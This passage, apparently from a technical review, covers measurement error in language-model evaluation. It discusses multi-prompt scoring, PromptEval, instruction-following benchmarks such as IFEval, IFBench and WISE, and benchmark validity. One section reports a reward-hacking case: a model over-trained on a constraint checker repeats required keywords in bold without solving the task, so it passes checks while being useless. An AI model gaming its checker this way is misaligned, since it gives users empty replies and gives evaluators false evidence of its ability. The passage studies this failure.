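The size of the error also depends on whether a score describes a fixed set of prompts or a wider population of them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed this for test questions in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). NIST's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on the exact questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, performance on the larger population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider confidence intervals because the benchmark is a sample of that population. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

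The report recommends generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together, and applies them to 22 language models on three benchmarks. These statistical models make more assumptions than a simple average but give narrower intervals when those assumptions hold. They also divide the variance into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about data tables and the other about logical fallacies. Their results on any single question were more consistent for the table task, but the table questions differed more in difficulty than the fallacy questions did.

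Two constraints in an instruction-following test could have the same compliance rate but differ in how consistently a model satisfies them on each item. A model might always satisfy a keyword constraint on 83% of items and never on the rest, yet satisfy a word limit about 83% of the time on any given item. A user would have a reason to try again only when the model missed the word limit.

The distinction between a fixed set of questions and a population also explains why, in Messing's work, spreading calls over several prompts roughly halved the error at large budgets compared with using one prompt, even though prompts contributed just 2.7% of the variance on MMLU. The gain appeared only after the test had used every question in its pool. If the target is accuracy on that pool, the questions then add no sampling error, and the choice of prompt becomes one of the main remaining sources of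 error.

Likewise, if a tester cares only about the six WISE sentences and uses all six, the choice of wording adds no sampling error, and the standard error with 541 calls is about 2.1 points. The 3.9 points in the projection apply to claims about other wordings of the same kind.

Many studies test too few prompts to support claims about prompts in general. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three prompting strategies as a sample of all those in common use: a basic prompt, one that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and one that imitates the use of retrieved documents. It concludes that prompts contribute little variance relative to other sources. Even if the three prompts were sampled at random and prompt effects were normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about half to six times the estimate. The conclusion may hold for these three strategies, but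 it is weak evidence that other prompts would affect scores as little.

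## Protocols that score a model over many prompts

Multi-prompt evaluation tests a model on the same items in several wordings and summarises the scores. The tester first decides what the score is for, then writes the variants, checks that they specify the same task, and divides the available model calls among items, variants and repeated runs. After scoring the replies, the tester summarises the results and estimates the margin of error. The summary can be an average or a lowest score, for example, and this choice can change which model ranks first.

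### The study that proposed multi-prompt evaluation

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) proposed scoring each model over many prompts, after testing 20 language models on 39 tasks, with over 6.5 million scored instances. Most benchmarks at the time used one instruction template per task, a fixed text with a gap for each new question.

For 25 of the tasks, the team had GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase the original prompt templates in three ways. The model rephrased the original, described the task and then wrote templates from the description, or did similar work in three separate steps using worked examples. One team member checked all roughly 5,000 paraphrases and accepted 90% of those for the LMENTRY benchmark and 84% of those for BIG-bench Hard. A second person checked 375 and mostly agreed. For the other 14 tasks, the team used paraphrases that people had written for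 an earlier study.

Mizrahi and colleagues used Kendall's W to measure how consistently different templates ranked the models. W is 1 when every template gives the same ranking and close to 0 when the rankings are unrelated. It exceeded 0.85 for only two of the 25 tasks. On one BIG-bench Hard task, the model T0pp ranked first under one paraphrase and ninth under another. On 15 of the tasks, the team also found pairs of paraphrases that ranked the models in largely opposite orders. But each of these pairs was the most extreme of thousands, so they are weak evidence of how much two typical paraphrases would disagree.

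LMENTRY is the closest of the three benchmarks to an instruction-following test, because its tasks include writing a word without a given letter. That task had the lowest agreement between templates, at 0.27. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in its template lowered Flan-T5-large's accuracy by 28 points on average but raised Flan-T5-XL's by 46. The published accuracies for the task are all multiples of 1/26, so it probably has one item for each letter of the alphabet. With so few items, a score has a standard error of up to ten points. This noise would lower the agreement, but it can't explain a change of 46 points.

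The 16 models in the main experiment are old and small, with at most 15 billion parameters each. BIG-bench responses also had to match the expected answer exactly, and Hua and colleagues blamed this kind of rigid scoring for much of the prompt sensitivity found in earlier research. The study is therefore better evidence that single-template rankings can fail than of how often they fail for current models.

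### Average, best-case and combined scores

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that different users need different summaries. If $s_v$ is a model's accuracy with template $v$, and there are $V$ templates, their three main measures are

$$\text{AvgP} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} s_v, \qquad \text{MaxP} = \max_v s_v, \qquad \text{CPS} = \text{MaxP}\,\bigl(1 - (\text{MaxP} - \text{AvgP})\bigr).$$

"State of What Art?" recommends the average score (AvgP) for developers presenting a new model. The best score (MaxP) suits someone building an application around one fixed template, since they can search for the template that works best. The combined performance score (CPS) is for products such as a general chatbot, which need a model that is both capable and consistent.

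On LMENTRY's rhyming task, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B shared first place with a best score of 0.74, but their averages were only 0.17 and 0.15. Falcon's combined score is 0.74 × (1 − 0.57), or about 0.32, where 0.57 is the gap between its best and average scores. The combined score is hard to interpret because it isn't the accuracy a user would see under any template. It can also fall when a model's best score rises. If the average stays at 0.50, raising the best score from 0.75 to 0.90 lowers the combined score from 0.56 to 0.54.

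The best template's score usually overstates its true accuracy, because a template often wins partly by chance. Suppose that 240 templates all have a true accuracy of 50%, and a tester tries each on its own set of 100 questions. The highest score will be about 64% on average. For this reason, Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to confirm the winning template on new questions.

*On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that the top-ranked prompt often changes from one evaluation to another, especially with a small budget. It recommends choosing the prompt with the highest lower confidence bound. For example, a prompt with 18 correct answers out of 20 scores 90%, but the lower bound of its approximate 95% confidence interval is 77%. A prompt with 850 correct out of 1,000 scores 85% with a lower bound of 83%, so it is the safer choice.

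Mizrahi and colleagues also found that removing the faulty paraphrases barely changed the model rankings, and suggested that testers could skip the manual check. That is reasonable for rankings by average or best score, but riskier for the scores themselves. If 10% of the paraphrases change the task, every model's average could fall by up to ten points without changing the rankings. Skipping the check is riskier still for a lowest score, which may come from a single faulty paraphrase.

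### A small test from start to finish

Suppose a company wants a model for a public writing tool whose users often ask for an exact number of words. Users will phrase the request differently, so the prompt variants should be sentences that people read as the same requirement, even if some are harder to follow. The six sentences in WISE's experiment with "avoid" and "except" wordings roughly meet this standard, since annotators read each as an exact count at least 18 times out of 20. The company would do better to collect phrasings from its users' messages.

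With 100 questions, six wordings and three replies per prompt, the test takes 1,800 calls per model. Repeated replies reduce the error least, so 300 questions with one reply per prompt would usually be a better use of the same number of calls. Zhan and colleagues used three replies and scored them all with the same word-counting program. The table shows their results for three models, with summaries calculated from the six scores.

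| Wording form or summary | Claude Opus 4.8 (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 80.7 | 56.3 | 63.7 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 78.3 | 40.0 | 42.7 |
| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words. | 67.7 | 57.7 | 57.7 |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N. | 59.7 | 50.3 | 54.3 |
| Use no word count except N. | 24.0 | 41.7 | 32.3 |
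| Your answer should have no length other than N words. | 67.0 | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| **Average** | 62.9 | 50.1 | 52.2 |
| **Lowest score** | 24.0 | 40.0 | 32.3 |
| **Gap between highest and lowest** | 56.7 | 17.7 | 31.4 |
| **Combined score (CPS)** | 66.3 | 53.3 | 56.4 |

Opus has the highest average and combined scores of the three models, but the worst lowest score. The company can choose between Opus and Sonnet by estimating how often its users would write something like "Use no word count except N". Over the other five sentences, Opus averages 70.7% and Sonnet 51.7%. If users write those five equally often, Sonnet is the better choice only if more than about half of all requests use the sixth sentence. That is very unlikely, so Opus suits this tool better.

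Opus's lead over GPT-5.5 also depends on which of the six sentences is used. Opus leads by 10.7 points on average, but the difference ranges from 35.6 points in its favour to 8.3 points against it. If the six sentences were a random sample of similar ones, a 95% interval for the average lead would run from about −5 to 26 points, so the test can't confirm that Opus would lead over all wordings of this kind. The lead is more certain for these six sentences alone.

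### What WISE recommends reporting

Zhan and colleagues recommend reporting the usual score for the plain instruction along with the average score over wordings, the score with the worst wording, and the gap between the best and worst. They also report whether failing replies are too long or too short, since models with equal compliance can fail in different ways. These are their results for each set of wordings, averaged over the models in their main analysis.

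| Test | Plain form (%) | Average (%) | Worst form (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact count, main six sentences | 49.5 | 42.5 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| Exact count, "avoid" and "except" sentences | 49.2 | 32.0 | 18.7 | 30.5 |
| Exact count, sentence length and number position | 54.9 | 43.4 | 33.8 | 21.1 |
| One use of a given keyword | 77.4 | 59.0 | 44.3 | 33.2 |
| Between 8 and 12 words | 89.4 | 85.3 | 80.6 | 8.8 |
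| JSON only | 13.1 | 16.6 | 13.1 | 7.6 |

The first two rows cover the same eleven models and the same questions, but the average over wordings is ten points lower in the second row. This is because the second set contains more wordings that the models handle poorly, not because the models are worse at counting words. Reports of an average or worst score therefore need to list the wordings used. Zhan and colleagues also warn against basing a universal leaderboard on the worst score.

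Averaging over models can also hide differences between them. In the second row, the gap is 30.5 points for the group but 56.7 for Opus and 17.7 for Sonnet. The lowest-scoring wording can differ from model to model, so the lowest group score may be higher than the average of each model's own lowest score.

The scheme measures how stable the ranking is in four ways: the share of model pairs that reverse, the correlation with the ranking under the plain instruction, the largest move by any one model, and the overlap between the two top-three lists (the number of models in both lists divided by the number in either). Under "Use no word count except N", the rank correlation is 0.51, the largest move is four places, and the top-three lists share only GPT-5.5 out of five different models, an overlap of 0.20. Under "Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words", the correlation is 0.84 and no model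 moves more than two places.

### The question each summary answers

| Summary | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average | How often does the model comply over this mix of wordings? | It depends on how much weight each wording gets |
| Lowest score for any wording | How badly does the model do if a user happens to choose the worst of these wordings? | One odd or faulty variant can determine it |
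| Low quantile, such as the 5th percentile | What score does the model reach with nearly all of the wordings? | It needs many variants |
| All-must-pass, such as reliable@k | On what share of items does the model comply with every wording? | It falls as variants are added, partly because of random noise |
| Best score | How well does the model do with a carefully chosen prompt? | It is too high without a second test |

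The lowest score and the all-must-pass score can differ widely. If three wordings each produce 90 passes on the same 100 items, the average and the lowest score are both 90%. The all-must-pass score is also 90% if the model fails the same ten items every time, but it drops to 70% if the model fails a different ten under each wording. A user who repeats one kind of request in slightly different words would notice that difference.

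A low quantile is less sensitive to one strange prompt variant than the lowest score is, but only if the test has enough variants. With six variants, each makes up about 17% of the set, so the 5th percentile is the lowest score.

### PromptEval's estimate for many templates

Estimating useful quantiles of a model's scores across prompts may require a hundred templates, and running a whole benchmark with each would take a hundred times as many model calls as a normal test. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval to estimate these quantiles from a small fraction of those calls.

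PromptEval first chooses which combinations of template and item to run. It balances the choice so that each template gets about the same number of items and each item appears with about the same number of templates. It then fits a statistical model from educational testing to the passes and failures. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability that the language model passes item $i$ with template $v$ is

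$$p_{iv} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_v - b_i)}},$$

where $a_v$ is how helpful the template is and $b_i$ is how difficult the item is. For example, if $a_v = 1$ and $b_i = 0$, the probability is 73%. With a less helpful template ($a_v = 0$) it is 50%, and with the less helpful template and a harder item ($b_i = 1$) it is 27%. PromptEval can predict this last result without running that combination, because it has seen the template with other items and the item with other templates.

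Finally, PromptEval estimates each template's score by combining the real results with predictions for the missing ones:

$$\hat{s}_v = \frac{1}{N}\Bigl(\sum_{i\ \text{tested}} Y_{iv} + \sum_{i\ \text{untested}} \hat{p}_{iv}\Bigr).$$

$N$ is the number of items, and $Y_{iv}$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Sorting the estimated scores gives the median, the 5th percentile or any other quantile. More advanced versions also use features of each template's text, such as its line breaks and colons or a numerical summary of its meaning, so that results from one template can improve the estimate for a similar one.

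An MMLU subject has about 250 questions on average, so two ordinary single-template tests take about 500 calls. Spreading those calls over 100 templates leaves five per template. If a tester averaged those five results, the estimate for a template with a true accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of about 20 points. The estimated scores would be far more spread out than the true accuracies, and the estimated 5th percentile would be much too low. PromptEval reduces this problem by using all 500 results to estimate each template's score.

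Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on existing results for MMLU, BIG-bench Hard and LMENTRY, where they could compare its estimates with the true scores. All versions of the method were more accurate than simple averages. According to the abstract, it accurately estimates quantiles over 100 MMLU templates with as many model calls as two single-template tests, or two to four according to the conclusion. Estimating the median takes the fewest calls, and extreme quantiles, which matter most to someone worried about bad wordings, take more.

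The mathematical guarantee holds only if the formula for $p_{iv}$ is correct and the estimates of its parameters approach their true values as the test grows. The formula has no item-by-prompt interaction, so it assumes that a template that helps on one item helps on every item. This assumption can fail in instruction-following tests. In WISE, "avoid" wordings lowered average compliance with keyword constraints but raised it for JSON, so a test that mixed the two constraints would need separate template effects for each. PromptEval also estimates a score for each template, not the share of items that pass with every template, so it doesn't replace a test that measures that share.

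A tester who wants only an average doesn't need PromptEval. Mizrahi and colleagues estimated averages for OpenAI's models cheaply by choosing a random paraphrase for each question and repeating the whole test 20 times. PromptEval's advantage was also smaller when Maia Polo and colleagues used only a fifth as many templates.

Their MMLU results show that extra templates don't always change the overall conclusion. Averaged over all 57 subjects, scores varied relatively little between templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct was consistently the best of the 15 models. Within a single subject, however, the best and worst templates typically differed by about ten points.

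### Later methods

*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) estimates the average and variance of a model's score from a random sample of prompt versions with the same meaning. The leading models tested this way differed in both their average scores and how much their scores varied.

The number of wordings a tester needs depends on how much scores vary between them and how much error the tester will accept. If scores have a standard deviation of $s$ across wordings, the tester needs about $(1.96\,s/e)^2$ random wordings to estimate the true average within $e$ points with 95% confidence. With the 8.1-point standard deviation from the main WISE experiment, that is about ten wordings to get within five points and about 63 to get within two.

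*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tests 23 models on two kinds of reworded prompts and reports the results separately. One set replaces words with synonyms but keeps technical terms, and the other changes the sentence structure, for example from active to passive. Separate results show which kind of change a model handles badly, which a single average over all paraphrases would hide.

Averaging over prompts can also make judge models more consistent. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) describes a method that rewrites the judge's prompt, keeps the versions with the same meaning and collects a verdict from each. It then favours sets of verdicts with fewer contradictions, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Contradictions are a reasonable sign of an unreliable judge. But a judge that always prefers the longer reply would rarely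 contradict itself, so the method's results still need to be compared with human verdicts.

### Picking the best of many attempts

With a fixed template, a developer can try several setups and publish the most favourable result. In the main WISE experiment, the developers of three models would each have reason to prefer a different instruction. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the plain instruction, 62.7% to 58.3%, but Sonnet won 67.0% to 64.7% with "Never use more or fewer than N words". Kimi K2.6 rose from 34.3% to 44.3% with "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words".

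Messing estimates how much a developer can gain from such selection. If the developer tries $K$ setups whose scores differ only by chance, and publishes the highest, the expected gain is

$$\text{E}[\max(Z_1, \dots, Z_K)] \cdot \sigma.$$

Each $Z$ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The first factor is about 0.6 for two attempts, 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27. Because this factor grows slowly, a few attempts bring much of the benefit, and the most effective protection is to reduce $\sigma$ by averaging over more conditions.

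Messing applied the formula to Chatbot Arena with 27 attempts, the number of private Llama 4 variants that researchers had earlier found on the site before the model's launch. Only the best result became public. Chatbot Arena rates models on the Elo scale from chess, where a 56-point lead corresponds to winning about 58% of comparisons. The table gives the expected gain in Elo points for the votes in his sample (a median of 163 per model) and projected to 3,464 votes, the median at a model's launch.

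| Scoring method | Gain in the sample | Projected gain at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 45 | 10 |
| One judge model, one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| One judge model, five prompts | 46 | – |
| Three judge models, one prompt | 46 | – |
| Three judge models, five prompts | 32 | 7 |

Averaging over both judges and prompts cuts the gain from 56 to 32 points, while averaging over only one cuts it to 46. More votes reduce the gain from human voting to 10 points, but the gain with one judge and one prompt stays at 41 because extra votes don't remove the effect of that judge and prompt.

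The 56-point figure applies to a hypothetical leaderboard that uses a judge model, whereas the real one uses human votes, so it is not an estimate of what Llama 4 gained. The 27 variants may also have differed in quality, so part of the winner's lead could have been real.

Averaging scores over many prompts offers less protection if developers can choose the prompts. A benchmark can prevent this by fixing the set before anyone tests a model and requiring results for every prompt in it.

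### What benchmarks and developers report

Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and three annotation studies. None of the benchmarks separately estimated the variance from prompts. AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena publish confidence intervals that reflect the choice of items, while SWE-bench and Tau-bench publish no intervals at all. Others, including MLE-bench and PaperBench, report only the variation between repeated runs. OpenAI uses a similar method in its GPT-5 system card and acknowledges that it can make the intervals too narrow.

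Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on command-line tasks, shows how much these omissions can matter. The leaderboard's intervals cover only the variation between repeated runs, and they don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When he added the variation between harnesses, the software that supplies a model's system prompt and tools, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

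Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that evaluators implement even simple benchmarks in different ways, but concludes that the prompt usually has a small effect on modern reasoning models' scores on these benchmarks. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. That difference wasn't statistically significant, because the benchmark has only 198 questions and repeated runs of the same setup varied by a similar amount. Epoch AI adds that the prompt can have a large effect when a model works as an agent.

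These findings don't show how often developers use several wordings when they publish an instruction-following score for a new model. A standard IFEval percentage counts as a multi-prompt result only if the developer also reports scores for other variants of the prompts.

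## What averaging over prompts cannot correct

With enough items and repeated runs, a multi-prompt average settles near a value with three parts, apart from the average difficulty of the items, which all models share:

$$\bar{Y}_m \approx \theta_m + b_m + \sum_f p_f\, w_{mf}.$$

As before, $\theta_m$ is the model's ability and $w_{mf}$ is the effect of wording $f$. The weight $p_f$ is the share of the test that uses that wording, and $b_m$ is the combined effect of everything that stays the same under every prompt, such as the checker. Adding wordings reduces the influence of any single one, but it doesn't establish which weights are right or change $b_m$.

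### No agreed population of prompts

Suppose that model A complies with 80% of plainly worded instructions and 40% of awkwardly worded ones, while model B scores 65% and 60%. If a share $p$ of the test uses plain wording, A averages $40 + 40p$ and B averages $60 + 5p$. A leads only if $35p > 20$, so plain wording must make up more than 4/7 (about 57%) of the test.

| Share of plain wording (%) | Model A (%) | Model B (%) |
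|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60.0 | 62.5 |
| 60 | 64.0 | 63.0 |
| 90 | 76.0 | 64.5 |

In a test with ten equally weighted wordings, replacing one awkward wording with a plain one can change which model ranks first. Adding more test items wouldn't show which ranking is right, because each is correct for its own mix of wordings.

A tester could instead copy the mix of wordings that people use. For *WILDIFEVAL*, Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) collected 7,523 requests that visitors typed into Chatbot Arena and split them into 24,731 distinct constraints. About 65% of the constraints begin with a verb. The most common is "provide" (21.1%), followed by "do" (19.2%), which presumably includes many cases of "do not", and "write" (8.7%).

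These percentages can't serve as weights, because GPT-4o wrote the list of constraints. In the paper's illustration, a user's request for "a 100 words summary" becomes a full sentence requiring the summary to be 100 words. Later in the same illustration, this becomes "around 100 words", which is a looser requirement. The selection also favours explicit wording, because a language model judged whether each request contained constraints, and the team kept only the 10% of requests the model was most confident about. The team also thinned out the few constraints that appeared in more than 40 requests, which makes the most common phrasings look slightly rarer than they are.

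The original requests are more useful. A tester could pick out every message that sets a length limit, group the phrasings, and use their counts as weights. Those weights would still reflect the phrasings of visitors to one website, some of whom were trying to trick the models into saying forbidden things. Staff at a law firm would use a different mix of phrasings, and so would software that fills in a template. Publishing the score for each wording alongside the average lets readers apply weights that suit their own use.

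### Too few wordings, or too few writers

Even when testers agree on a population of wordings, a small sample, such as the six in WISE, can't show precisely how much scores vary across it. The table shows how larger samples help, assuming that the wordings are chosen at random, their effects are normally distributed, and the measured standard deviation is 8 points. The second column gives the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation. The last column gives the chance that the sample contains no example of a troublesome kind of phrasing that makes up 5% of the population.

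| Wordings tested | Range for the true standard deviation (points) | Chance of missing the troublesome kind (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 to 23.0 | 77 |
| 10 | 5.5 to 14.6 | 60 |
| 30 | 6.4 to 10.8 | 21 |
| 100 | 7.0 to 9.3 | 0.6 |

Testing only a few wordings also widens the margin of error for the average. With five wordings, the standard error from wording is $8/\sqrt{5}$, or 3.6 points. The usual multiplier of 1.96 gives a margin of 7.0 points, but it assumes the tester knows the true standard deviation. Allowing for the small sample raises the multiplier to 2.78 and the margin to 9.9 points. Messing used 1.96 with only four prompts on MMLU, and his intervals still contained the true score at least 97% of the time, probably because prompts contributed little of the variance. If wording affects scores as much as it does in WISE, intervals calculated this way would probably be too narrow.

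PromptEval makes a large set of wordings affordable, but people still have to check that they all ask for the same thing.

The sample is also less varied than it looks if one language model writes every variant, because the variants may share its style. A hundred paraphrases from GPT-4o may be more like a hundred sentences from one person than one sentence from each of a hundred people. If $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation between writers' styles and $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation between one writer's sentences, the variance of an average over $V$ sentences from one writer is

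$$\sigma_s^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{V}.$$

For example, if $\sigma_s$ is 3 points and $\sigma_w$ is 5, ten paraphrases from one model give a standard error of 3.4 points, and a hundred give 3.0. Ten paraphrases divided among five writers give 2.1. The size of $\sigma_s$ in real instruction-following tests is uncertain, but Romanou and colleagues suspected an effect of this kind when paraphrases lowered scores only slightly in Brittlebench. Having several models and some people write the paraphrases would reduce the risk and show whether style matters.

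### Errors shared by every prompt

If a fifth of a test's items ask for at least 400 words but the software cuts every reply off after about 300, a model that otherwise makes no mistakes will score 80% with each of 20 wordings. These scores are identical, but each is 20 points too low, so their average is too. A checker that rejects the same correct replies under every wording has the same effect.

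System prompts and decoding settings are less clear-cut because they often have no correct value. A tester who describes the same persona in every system prompt, for example, learns only how the model performs with that persona. Always choosing the most probable next token makes results look steadier, but Messing notes that it hides variation that would appear with random sampling. It also does not guarantee identical results. He cites earlier work in which differences in computing infrastructure caused accuracy to vary with a standard deviation of up to nine points, even with deliberate randomness turned off.

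A shared error, like a wording effect, cancels in a comparison only if it affects both models equally. For example, a limit on reply length lowers scores more for a model that writes long introductions, or one whose hidden reasoning counts towards the limit.

Messing recommends handling choices such as temperature and scoring method by averaging over several settings or reporting how the score changes with each one. A tester could rerun some of the items with twice the output limit and a second system prompt. Those reruns won't fix a faulty checker, which has to be compared with human judgements. Bean and colleagues also recommend an error analysis to check whether failures correlate with something the benchmark isn't meant to measure. In the invented test, sorting the failures by requested length would expose the problem, because every failure comes from an item that asks for at least 400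 words.

### Constraint types missing from the benchmark

Writing each of IFEval's 25 constraint types in ten ways produces 250 phrasings but no new types. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to test how models handle constraints that IFEval doesn't contain. It has 300 prompts and 58 new constraint types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions or writing every Nth word in French. The team added these constraints to real, unreleased chatbot requests, and people checked that each constraint suited its request.

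In mid-2025, many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only two billion parameters. On IFBench, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. Newer versions have since replaced both models, so these scores are evidence of a gap between the benchmarks at the time, not of what current models can do.

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. The gap between scores on IFEval and on the team's own benchmark doesn't prove this alone, because the team deliberately included challenging constraints. A model that had seen neither benchmark would probably do worse at keeping a 2:1 ratio of sentence types than at leaving out commas.

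Their training experiments help separate difficulty from unfamiliarity. The experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes replies and the checker's results serve as the reward. The training constraints came from IFEval and a new set of 29 types that appear in neither benchmark. The table shows accuracy before and after training.

| Model | IFEval before (%) | IFEval after (%) | IFBench before (%) | IFBench after (%) |
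|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |

The models improved by 15 to 28 points on IFBench without training on its constraints, so a lack of training probably explains part of the original gap. However, the training set was still related to the test, because the team designed it to cover skills that models lacked, such as counting and copying text. After training, all three models still scored about 30 points or more lower on IFBench than on IFEval.

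Neither benchmark represents ordinary requests well. *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* (2024) compared IFEval with RealInstruct, a set of real users' instructions to AI assistants. Only 6.3% of the users' constraints matched any of IFEval's 25 types, and 11 of those types never appeared. In WildIFEval, the most common constraints concern content, such as what to include, avoid or emphasise. Users also set lengths, and models had the most trouble with those, especially exact counts. WISE therefore tests a real weakness, but in only a small part of what people ask for.

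IFBench adds new types of constraints, but only ones that a program can check, and Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that some may seem contrived. *LIFT* adds constraints on content and constraints that apply to only part of a reply. Adding types broadens the range of instructions tested, which rephrasing prompts cannot do, but a benchmark with more types can still leave out important ones.

A tester can treat the choice of constraint types as another source of error. If compliance has a standard deviation of 20 points across types, a random sample of 25 types gives a standard error of 4 points, and testing more wordings won't reduce it. Even that estimate is optimistic for IFEval, because its types aren't a random sample of what users want. Messing makes the same point about a toxicity benchmark that omits coded hate speech, saying it would yield "precise and incomplete estimates".

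### Training on the benchmark's own constraints

Developers often train models on the kinds of constraint that IFEval tests. Pyatkin and colleagues note that many technical reports include a section on improving instruction following, usually with purpose-made synthetic data. Nvidia's report on Nemotron-4 340B, for instance, describes combining synthetic instructions with constraints from IFEval's list. This is a reasonable way to teach a useful skill, but it affects how a high score should be interpreted.

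In one experiment, Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model on their 29 new constraint types plus between 5 and 25 of IFEval's. Accuracy on IFEval was highest with all 25, while accuracy on IFBench depended much less on how many they included. Training on IFEval's constraints thus raised the IFEval score more than it improved the model's handling of other constraints.

Scores also depend on whether a model was trained on the numbers that appear in the test's instructions. In another experiment, the training and test prompts used separate ranges. For example, the training prompts set a maximum somewhere from 20 to 40 sentences, and the test prompts set one from 1 to 20. Models trained this way did consistently worse on IFEval than models trained on the same range as the test. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the same range, and often better.

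Testing with new wordings can catch a model that has learned only stock phrases, but not one trained on the constraint types themselves, because that training raises the score under every wording. Once researchers publish their prompt variants, developers can train on those too, as Dong and colleagues did with cousin prompts. IFBench's code has been public since 2025, so newer models may have already seen its constraints in training.

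This can happen without cheating. Bean and colleagues point out that when many developers try to improve on the same benchmark, they gradually select methods that suit it. They recommend keeping some test items private and suggest that automatically generated tasks can keep a benchmark up to date. For instruction following, the private set should contain new constraint types as well as new wordings. If a model does much better on the public prompts than on private ones of similar difficulty, training on the public prompts is a likely cause. However, outsiders can't check a private set for faulty prompts or checkers.

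### Precise scores without valid conclusions

Rewarding a model for passing the checker can also make its replies worse. In one of Pyatkin and colleagues' examples, a model had to work out how far a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most profit, in a reply of at least 972 words that included certain keywords and highlighted at least six sections. The over-trained model kept repeating the keywords in bold without working on the problem. If the repetition reaches 972 words, the reply can satisfy every constraint and still be useless. Rewording the constraints wouldn't expose the fault, because the checker would accept the same list of words each time.

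The damage also appeared on AlpacaEval 2, which tests general helpfulness. Tülu's score there fell from 33.5 to 21.3 as its IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2%. The team then added a second model that rated the overall quality of each reply. Replies that passed the checker earned a bonus if their quality rating exceeded a threshold and lost part of their reward if it didn't. This raised the AlpacaEval score to 31.6, but IFEval accuracy dropped to 86.1% and IFBench to 30%. A developer who looked only at constraint scores would have chosen the model that gave less helpful replies.

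Further evidence therefore has to come from outside the benchmark. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 53.4% had some evidence of construct validity. About 35% were compared with other benchmarks for similar abilities, and 31% with a more realistic setting.

Comparing benchmarks can provide evidence of convergent validity, which means that tests of the same ability agree, and discriminant validity, which means that they agree less with tests of other abilities. Kearns gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, which should correlate more strongly with each other than with a test of geography or history trivia. If all these correlations are equally strong, the mathematics scores may reflect some general strength of the model rather than its mathematical ability.

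WildIFEval has the first kind of evidence but not clearly the second. To validate it, Lior and colleagues report that its ranking of models has a Kendall correlation above 0.82 with IFEval's, so the two benchmarks order at least 91% of model pairs the same way. Its correlations with MMLU and GPQA are also above 0.82, even though those benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning. The 14 models range from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, and large models tend to do better on almost any benchmark.

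One way to allow for size is a partial correlation. If $r_{xy}$ is the correlation between two benchmarks and $r_{xz}$ and $r_{yz}$ are their correlations with model size, the correlation that remains after removing the linear effect of size is

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.80 with each other, and each correlates at 0.85 with model size. Their partial correlation, controlling for size, is only 0.28, so most of their apparent agreement arises because larger models tend to score higher on both.

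Kearns examined this problem with the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 BIG-bench Hard tasks. The average correlation between pairs of tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he removed the part that model size could predict. He then used factor analysis, which tries to explain many scores through a few underlying abilities. In a standard version, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared and tended to rise with model size. His own version includes size and uses an S-shaped curve to relate abilities to scores. In that version, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

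Kearns concludes that including model size showed the dominant factor to be illusory. However, a version with the S-shaped curve but without size divided the variance almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve seems to be the main reason the single factor split up. His approach also predicted scores on held-out tasks with a lower average error than an existing method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

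The study contains no instruction-following scores, so it can't validate IFEval or WISE. But its data came from a leaderboard that also tested models on IFEval, so a similar analysis is possible. A researcher could check whether, among models of similar size, IFEval scores correlate more strongly with scores on other instruction-following tests than with scores on mathematics or knowledge tests.

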